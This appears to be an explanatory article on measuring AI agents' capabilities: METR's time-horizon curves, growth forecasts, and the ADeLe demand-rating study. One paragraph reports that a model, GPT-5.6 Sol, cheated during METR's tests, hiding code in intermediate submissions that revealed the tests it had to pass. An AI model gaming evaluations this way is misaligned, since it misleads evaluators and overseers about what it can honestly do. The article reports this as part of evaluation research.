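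P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by 2^β. When t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds at a rate p gives

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time a model spends working. AI agents (models that work in steps with tools) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, though people often assume that a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the latest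 measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How success falls with task length

METR's logistic curve comes from psychological testing. The chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long people need to do the task. The curve doesn't describe what happens during an attempt, so it doesn't explain why a model that can do an eight-hour task might fail at a sixteen-hour one made up of two such tasks in a row.

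The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. If the chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same throughout, success falls exponentially with length, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

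The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula has only one number to fit, and it implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He compared the curves with METR's results only by eye and asked for a formal statistical test.

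Gus Hamilton (2026) supplied one, using a more general formula from the study of survival times, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k = 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. This might be because agents correct their mistakes, or because an agent that understands the task well enough to get through the beginning seldom goes wrong later. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he fitted, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. More capable models failed less often overall, but their k was no lower. For the people METR had timed, k was about 0.37.

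In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result because every model had a k significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a formula with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as the one it generalises. He puts the typical value of k for AI agents at about 0.6.

### An illustration with Claude Opus 4.5

METR's December 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, show how much the choice of curve matters. The model's 50% horizon is 289 minutes and its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, so METR's formula gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The table compares the three curves, all with h = 289 minutes. It is only an illustration because it uses a typical value of k instead of one fitted to this model.

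| | Logistic, β = 0.585 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 33% | 10% | 24% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 22% | 0.3% | 8% |

A company with 300 projects of 40 hours each would expect about 67 successes under the logistic curve and one under constant hazard. The 80% horizon under constant hazard also differs from METR's by a factor of more than three, but METR took its figure from its own logistic curve, so that figure is not an independent measurement.

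Lowering k to 0.48 makes the Weibull curve pass through both of METR's figures, so it matches the logistic curve exactly at 27 and 289 minutes. It then predicts 29% success at 16 hours and 15% at 40 hours, while the logistic curve predicts 33% and 22%. Uncertainty about the horizon itself makes a larger difference. In a note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's researchers gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the "true" value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With β unchanged, that interval implies a success rate between 14% and 40% on a 40-hour task.

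### Why the data cannot pick a curve

In Hamilton's comparison, the logistic curve fitted seven language models better and the Weibull curve the other seven, while an overall criterion slightly favoured the logistic. In March 2026 METR ran a stricter test, leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the Weibull and ordinary logistic curves did about as well as each other. But the omitted tasks came from the same suite, so the test shows how well each curve predicts within METR's tested range and provides little evidence about 40-hour tasks.

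The curves differ most at high success rates, which matter to users who need reliability. Ord reports that the length of task a model completes 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull fits as under the logistic fits. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, roughly calculated from the logistic curve that a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a far larger suite of tasks. METR estimates in its limitations note that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

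Even if researchers knew k exactly, it would not show that agents correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other, easier half, with a constant hazard on each. Over the first hour of task length, its average success rate falls from 100% to 72%, a relative loss of 28%. Between 10 and 11 hours, it falls only from 25% to 23%, a relative loss of 7%, because almost all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The average hazard has declined, though the agent did not become less likely to fail as it worked through any given task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of two-hour tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that tasks of equal length do vary a great deal in difficulty.

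The same ambiguity affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, while Hamilton's k of 0.37 gives 22%. People may recover from errors better than AI agents do. But the human data also combine strong and weak workers, and Ord points out that the success rate of a mixed group falls more slowly even if each person's hazard is constant.

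Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by inserting an error halfway through an agent's work and measuring how often the agent finds and repairs the damage, or by joining tasks on which its success rate is already known into longer chains. The answer would matter to anyone whose long tasks are all of one kind, because the success rate on those tasks could be far from the average. In the mixed example, the average success rate on 20-hour tasks is about 12%, but it is 25% for the easier kind and almost zero for the harder kind.

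### Measuring near the top of the range

The suite that METR used from January 2026 has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite had few of these left for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been a statistical artefact.

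When there are few hard tasks to constrain the curve, its position depends on fitting choices that used to be harmless. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing this mistake shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In its review that month, METR also reported refitting Opus 4.6's curve after changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. This happened because the logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless ones flatten the curve and make it cross 50% at a greater length.

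The mix of tasks matters at least as much. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference came from the RE-Bench research problems, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than measured, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizon estimates changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggests that the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower, but METR considers that result very uncertain. Most of METR's alternative analyses give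 results within the published intervals.

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it scored cheating (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement.

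How to score a cheated task depends on the conditions the score is meant to predict. Someone who wants to delegate honest work should count it as a failure. However it is scored, the attempt is little help in predicting what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly.

### The trend from one model to the next

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, with a fitted doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

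METR's researchers trust the slope of this line more than the horizon of any one model. If the suite's four-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI systems, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without making it steeper. By extending the line, the researchers predicted that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

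Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth about to level off would look much like exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, so it had already passed.

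METR rejects these sigmoid fits because the data barely constrain the ceiling. A sigmoid K/(1 + e^(−r(d − d₀))), where d is the date and K the ceiling, is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(d − d₀)) long before its midpoint d₀. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can produce almost the same early curve, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Different error measures also favour different curves. Kwa and colleagues minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself. Without the logarithm, overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold adds about as much error as misestimating GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 2.4%, so the early models barely affect the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison of the fits unfair, and that their models have more parameters.

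They also offer a causal account in which a model's ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then levels off. On this account, the long exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs and lasts only as long as they continue. They estimated that base models had passed their midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

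### Forecasts from a combined index

A longer record would help to tell these curves apart, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Models that share some benchmarks link the others together, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

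The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To give this a concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a second relationship between their scale and METR's horizons, in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every four months. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

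Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data by fitting the trend to models released before autumn 2024 and predicting the following year's scores on the index. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. They had deliberately chosen a cut-off just as such models arrived, to make the test as hard as possible. But small errors on the index grow when scores are converted to time horizons. An error of 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models at the time, doubles or halves the predicted horizon.

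When they estimated the date of a change in slope from the data, they found one in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That was some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so if the date is right, reasoning can't be the whole explanation. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time.

### The forecasts against later measurements

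The single sigmoid's forecast proved too low soon after it was published. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. At this sigmoid's inflection point, in June 2025, the longest measured horizon was about 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, and it then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's newer task suite, which also raised the estimate for GPT-5 to about three hours, explains part of the difference but not most of it.

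The two-part version did not diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026, so only later results can test it. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks than in its earlier suites. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, and only a few months of releases have followed the divergence, but they are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026.

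METR correctly predicted that time horizons would grow exponentially, but they grew faster than it first predicted. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. Doubling that every 207 days gives about 11 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, and the rate that Ho and colleagues used gives about 26 hours. Both are less than a working week of about 40 hours. If growth continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in METR's original forecast. Kwa and colleagues had noted in 2025 that o3 was above their trend and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

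None of these curves includes the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues warn that their forecast would be too high if developers could no longer increase training computation as fast as before, and too low if AI systems sped up AI research. There is now some evidence of such a speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. If that estimate is correct, AI-assisted research is changing the doubling time, and a line through past release dates doesn't account for this.

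### From METR's tasks to other work

A time horizon holds only for tasks like those METR used. As Epoch AI points out, chess software from the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days on chess, but this would not have shown what computers would do in an office. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the artificial tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times were used to measure how long the tasks take humans.

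The growth rate of the time horizon (the trend's slope) may carry over to other kinds of tasks better than the horizon itself (its level). Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the set. METR also found similar exponential growth in several other domains.

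Data from inside AI companies suggest that this invariance has limits. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons estimated from capability indexes with records, released by OpenAI and Google, of AI systems doing their employees' work. He estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The index-based estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

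Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR bases its task lengths on how long the work takes people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts. Units that differ by a constant factor can't explain slower growth, but the period is short, and OpenAI's employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

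METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement, and the models did poorly on them. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to MIT Technology Review, as reported by Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR explains in its limitations note that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so an automatically scored benchmark tends to consist of the kind of task on which models improve fastest.

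## Predicting success on new tasks from what they demand: the ADeLe study

METR rates a task's difficulty only by how long it takes people, but tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. Researchers who knew which other features mattered could estimate a system's chance of success on a task that no system had tried. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a collection of test questions designed for this purpose, each rated for how much reasoning, knowledge and other abilities it requires.

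### Difficulty inferred from failures

Psychologists who design exams have long had to compare people who answered questions of different difficulty. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(success) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

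Here θ is the ability of the person or system and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% when ability is one unit lower. Extended versions give each question its own slope, or a minimum success rate to allow for lucky guesses. Epoch's combined index estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks in a similar way.

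In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) object to how AI researchers usually apply these models. If b comes only from the results, a high b means only that many systems failed the question. Two questions with the same b may require entirely different skills, and the model doesn't show how to write a new question of a chosen difficulty. A task that no system has attempted has no b, so the Rasch model cannot predict success on it.

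The ADeLe study compares a benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of the eight respond, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea would set off more indicators, but the percentage doesn't help predict what would happen at temperatures outside the indicators' range.

The objection applies to the formula only when difficulty is inferred from results alone. The linear logistic test model, which dates from 1973, calculates the difficulty b as a weighted sum of features recorded for each question. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this model can generalise to new questions. METR's curve also avoids the circularity, because METR times people on its tasks separately from testing AI systems on them.

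### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues take the view, mentioned earlier, that a capability is a disposition. Their standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding out how much force that takes. For an AI system, they write the disposition as a probability,

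p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour of interest (such as giving a correct answer), π is the set of relevant features of the task and setting, and θ stands for the properties of the system. A capability is the way this probability changes with what the task demands. If it changes with incentives instead, such as signs that someone is watching, they call the disposition a propensity.

Measuring a capability takes four steps. First, researchers specify the system, since a bare model and a product with filters and tools behave differently. Second, they propose which features of a task cause success or failure. Third, they find a way to measure those features without looking at the system's results. Fourth, they vary the features systematically and record how the success rate changes. Voudouris and colleagues argue that none of this requires understanding how the system works internally.

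They illustrate the procedure with arithmetic. A system's success might depend on the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the number of carries, all of which researchers can count before testing any system on the problem. The measurement then gives success as a function of these features. Success might decline gradually with more digits but drop suddenly after a certain number of steps.

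An example with invented numbers shows how this would predict success on an untried problem. Suppose a system's θ is 4, and each step adds 0.5 to the difficulty, each digit 0.3 and each carry 0.2. A problem with three steps, three-digit numbers and two carries has a difficulty of 2.8, which gives a success rate of 77%. The same problem with eight steps has a difficulty of 5.3 and a predicted success rate of 21%. The forecaster can make this prediction even if nobody has tested the system on more than five steps, but it assumes that the eighth step adds as much difficulty as the third. If the system fails to retain its intermediate results after six steps, its real success rate could be close to zero. The forecaster therefore needs to know which features matter and whether their effects stay the same beyond the tested range.

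Voudouris and colleagues hope that such functions could predict performance on tasks too dangerous to test. Researchers would measure a system on harmless tasks with the same demands and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They say the main scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share. Their arithmetic case is a toy example with no measurements.

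### How ADeLe rates a question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach on a large scale in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They collected 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, mostly published at AI conferences in 2024. All the questions were text-only and had an objectively correct answer. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both papers, so neither provides independent support for the other.

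The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR measures task length in almost the same way, but ADeLe treats it as one feature among many. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

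A question's *demand level* on an ability scale is how much of that ability the question requires, rated from 0 to 5+ before any system attempts it. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

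To make the scales comparable, the researchers used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l. Almost anyone could answer a level 1 question, one person in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The researchers leave a proper calibration of the scales to future work. The rule of thumb keeps the ratings independent of AI systems' results, as Voudouris and colleagues require. But a question that few people can answer is not necessarily hard for a language model, so the ratings have to be tested against AI systems' results.

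OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned all 289,944 ratings on the 18 scales. Five of the study's authors also rated a sample of 50 questions per scale. After they discussed their disagreements, their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently, but it is weaker evidence about whether outsiders could. Some of the authors' disagreements came from hard questions outside their expertise, where reliable ratings matter most for predicting success on harder tasks.

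GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the study, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This may be because it rated questions by how hard it found them, but its successes were also the easiest to predict with two methods that did not use its ratings. The researchers repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, and got similarly good predictions.

The ratings also show that a benchmark's name can be a poor description of what it tests. MedCalcBench is supposed to measure medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much attention a model needed to find details in the text. Zhou and colleagues wanted each benchmark to test the abilities its developers had named across a wide range of levels and to make only low demands on other abilities, but none of the 20 did both.

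### From ratings to an ability profile

For each model and each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot the success rate against the demand level. At level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they include only questions whose other demands are all at level 3 or below, so that failures are less likely to have another cause. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

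In a preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use Meta's Llama-3.1-405B to show how ability differs from a score. The model correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that counted towards its curve for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability was 4.3. If the researchers had repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40%, but the curve and the ability would have stayed the same. Ability therefore doesn't depend on the mix of levels in a test, as long as the success rate at each level doesn't change. The reweighting formula given earlier relies on the same assumption.

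A model's profile also does not depend on which other models were tested. In the study's supplement, Zhou and colleagues contrast this with factor analysis, which infers underlying abilities from the correlations between many models' scores. One such analysis found three abilities, and another soon afterwards found a single general ability, probably because it used different models.

Comparing profiles with demands can explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, whereas the hard OlymMATH problems demand about 4 and sometimes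 5. The profile explains the direction of the difference, but these scores were already known, so the comparison isn't a test of prediction.

### Predicting individual questions

To predict how each model would do on new questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on that model's results. The only inputs are a question's 19 ratings. Each tree sorts questions into groups by a series of checks, such as whether the logical demand is above 3. Its prediction for a new question is the model's success rate on the training questions in the same group, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees. Because training a forest requires the model's own results, the method cannot predict how an untested model will do.

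They compared this with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success directly.

Judging the predictions takes two measures. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. A predictor that gives every question the model's average success rate can be well calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. The table shows AUROC with calibration error in brackets, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

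| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The figures for the demand ratings are the same in the preprint and the version *Nature* published in April 2026. The figures for the text-based predictors on left-out benchmarks come from the preprint.

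On new questions from the same tasks, predictions based on the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model's, although their probabilities are more accurate. They do better when the questions come from a new source, probably because the text-based predictors had learned to recognise features of particular benchmarks, which didn't help on a new one. The performance of the ratings-based forest dropped less, but with an AUROC of 0.75 it still ranks a failure above a success in one pair out of four.

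The in-distribution figure partly reflects differences between benchmarks, which are easier to predict than results on individual questions. A predictor that could only identify which benchmark a question came from would still rank many pairs of questions correctly, because GPT-4o got 98.9% on a benchmark of date arithmetic and 27.2% on one about chemistry.

A low calibration error can also be misleading when it covers several benchmarks at once. Suppose a forest predicts a 60% success rate on two new benchmarks of equal size, and the model scores 40% on one and 80% on the other. The pooled predictions look perfectly calibrated, but the prediction for each benchmark is off by 20 points.

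### Why predictions get worse on new benchmarks

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues blame the drop mainly on gaps in their data. The 20 benchmarks cover only small parts of a 19-dimensional space, and a new benchmark may combine demands in ways that are missing from the forest's training data, such as advanced chemistry with long passages of text. They expect predictions for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar tasks if the training questions cover the space well.

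The collection also had few extremely hard questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, which left few failures to show where its limits were. Reasoning models did become the hardest to predict. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on left-out benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The figures for reasoning models are the better guide to today's leading systems, since most of those are reasoning models.

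The same drop could also occur if questions with identical ratings are harder in one benchmark than in another because of something the rubrics leave out, such as an unusual answer format. More training data would close the gaps the researchers describe, but it would not correct for a missing feature. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by checking whether predictions also fail on new benchmarks whose combinations of demands were already common in the training data.

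Some of the error would remain with any set of ratings, because many models answer the same question differently on different runs. Two wordings of a question can also get the same ratings but different answers, which is the problem Jo and Wilson describe for benchmarks in general. GPT-4o's ratings and the automatic grading of answers also contain mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues argue that their figures therefore understate how well the method could work.

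### Tasks harder than any in the collection

Microsoft's public summary of the study, *ADeLe*, presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks. The left-out benchmarks were new in their source and subject matter, but their questions were rated on the same scales from 0 to 5+, and the forest was trained on questions across that whole range. Accurate predictions on these benchmarks are evidence that the ratings also work for unfamiliar material, but they provide little evidence about tasks that demand more than any question in the collection.

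A random forest cannot predict how a model's success rate will change on questions harder than those in the training data. If the model succeeded on 60% of the training questions in a tree's most demanding group, the tree will predict 60% for every harder question. The ratings don't distinguish such questions anyway, because a question that deserves an 8 gets the same 5+ as one that deserves a 5.

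The ability curves continue past level 5, but their shape between levels 5 and 20 depends partly on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. By their rule of thumb, one person in 10^19 could answer a question at that level, so zero is a reasonable guess for current models.

The extra point makes little difference for a model whose success drops steeply between levels 1 and 5, but it matters much more when the curve is flat. For example, a hypothetical model might succeed on 70% of questions at level 1 and lose two percentage points with each level, down to 62% at level 5. A logistic curve through these five points alone reaches 50% between levels 10 and 11 and still predicts 30% success at level 20. A least-squares fit that includes the extra point reaches 50% just below level 6. An ability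 above 5 therefore depends on both measurements and an assumption about tasks that nobody has tested.

The supplement also gives a formula that can respond to higher demands, because it compares them with the model's abilities directly:

S = [(1/19) (Σᵢ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r)]^(1/r).

Here aᵢ is the model's ability on scale i, dᵢ is the question's demand on that scale, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The parameter r controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Of the values Zhou and colleagues tried, r = 0.25 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. This shows that simply subtracting demands from abilities captures much of the pattern, although they had estimated the abilities from the same collection of questions.

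The formula lets a model's other abilities make up for a serious shortfall in one, which would matter on very demanding tasks. If a model's abilities are three levels above the demands of an open-ended question on all 18 scales, the formula predicts a 77% chance of success. If the model is instead three levels short on one scale, the prediction falls only to 68%. A person who lacks one essential skill will usually fail however good their other skills are, and the same may be true of a model that faces a proof it cannot follow.

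The researchers plan to extend the scales with a second rubric, which would sort questions rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. They also want to add questions from harder benchmarks. But people or models would then have to judge the demands of questions that very few people can answer.

### Whether the demands are causes

Zhou and colleagues say that comparing demands with abilities gives "causal explanation and prediction". The demand ratings are a better candidate for a causal model than difficulties inferred from failures, because they describe features that could plausibly make a question hard and the researchers fixed them in advance. But the final step in Voudouris and colleagues' procedure is to vary the demands systematically, and the main predictions rest on existing questions, where any systematic variation would be accidental.

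If nearly all the questions with high logical demands were open-ended and most of the easier ones were multiple-choice, a random forest could predict equally well from logic or from unguessability. The two demands would lead to different predictions on a new benchmark of multiple-choice questions with difficult logic, and the training data could not show which was right. To find out, researchers could present the same question with and without answer options, or add a logical step while keeping the topic and format the same.

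The ratings do overlap in this way. For left-out benchmarks, atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.64, though none of them is an ability. Without those three ratings, the forest still reached 0.73, so the other ratings must contain much of the same information. A forest with only six ratings did almost as well as one with all 19. The overlap is convenient for prediction, but because of it, a high AUROC does not show which demands cause the failures.

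Some individual results are also hard to interpret causally. Success fell as the level of a question's dominant demand rose, except when that demand was spatial reasoning. Harder spatial reasoning is unlikely to make questions easier, so the exception probably reflects which questions were in the collection. The most useful rating overall was how much a question requires someone to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. GPT-4o might rate this demand highly whenever a wrong answer seems likely, which would make the rating partly a general estimate of difficulty instead of a separate cause.

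The researchers also claim that the small DeepSeek model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop greatly if that ability fell to 1. The claim follows from the profile and is plausible, since typical GSM8K problems demand level 2. Testing it would require weakening the model's quantitative reasoning while leaving its other abilities intact.

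Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their scales with generated questions in which the number of reasoning components increases step by step. They decided against it because each scale would have had its own units and the results would have been too narrow. This let them compare chemistry questions with logic puzzles, but they gave up the control that Voudouris and colleagues' arithmetic example provides. Researchers could combine the approaches by using generated questions to check whether one extra level on a scale has the effect that the curves imply.

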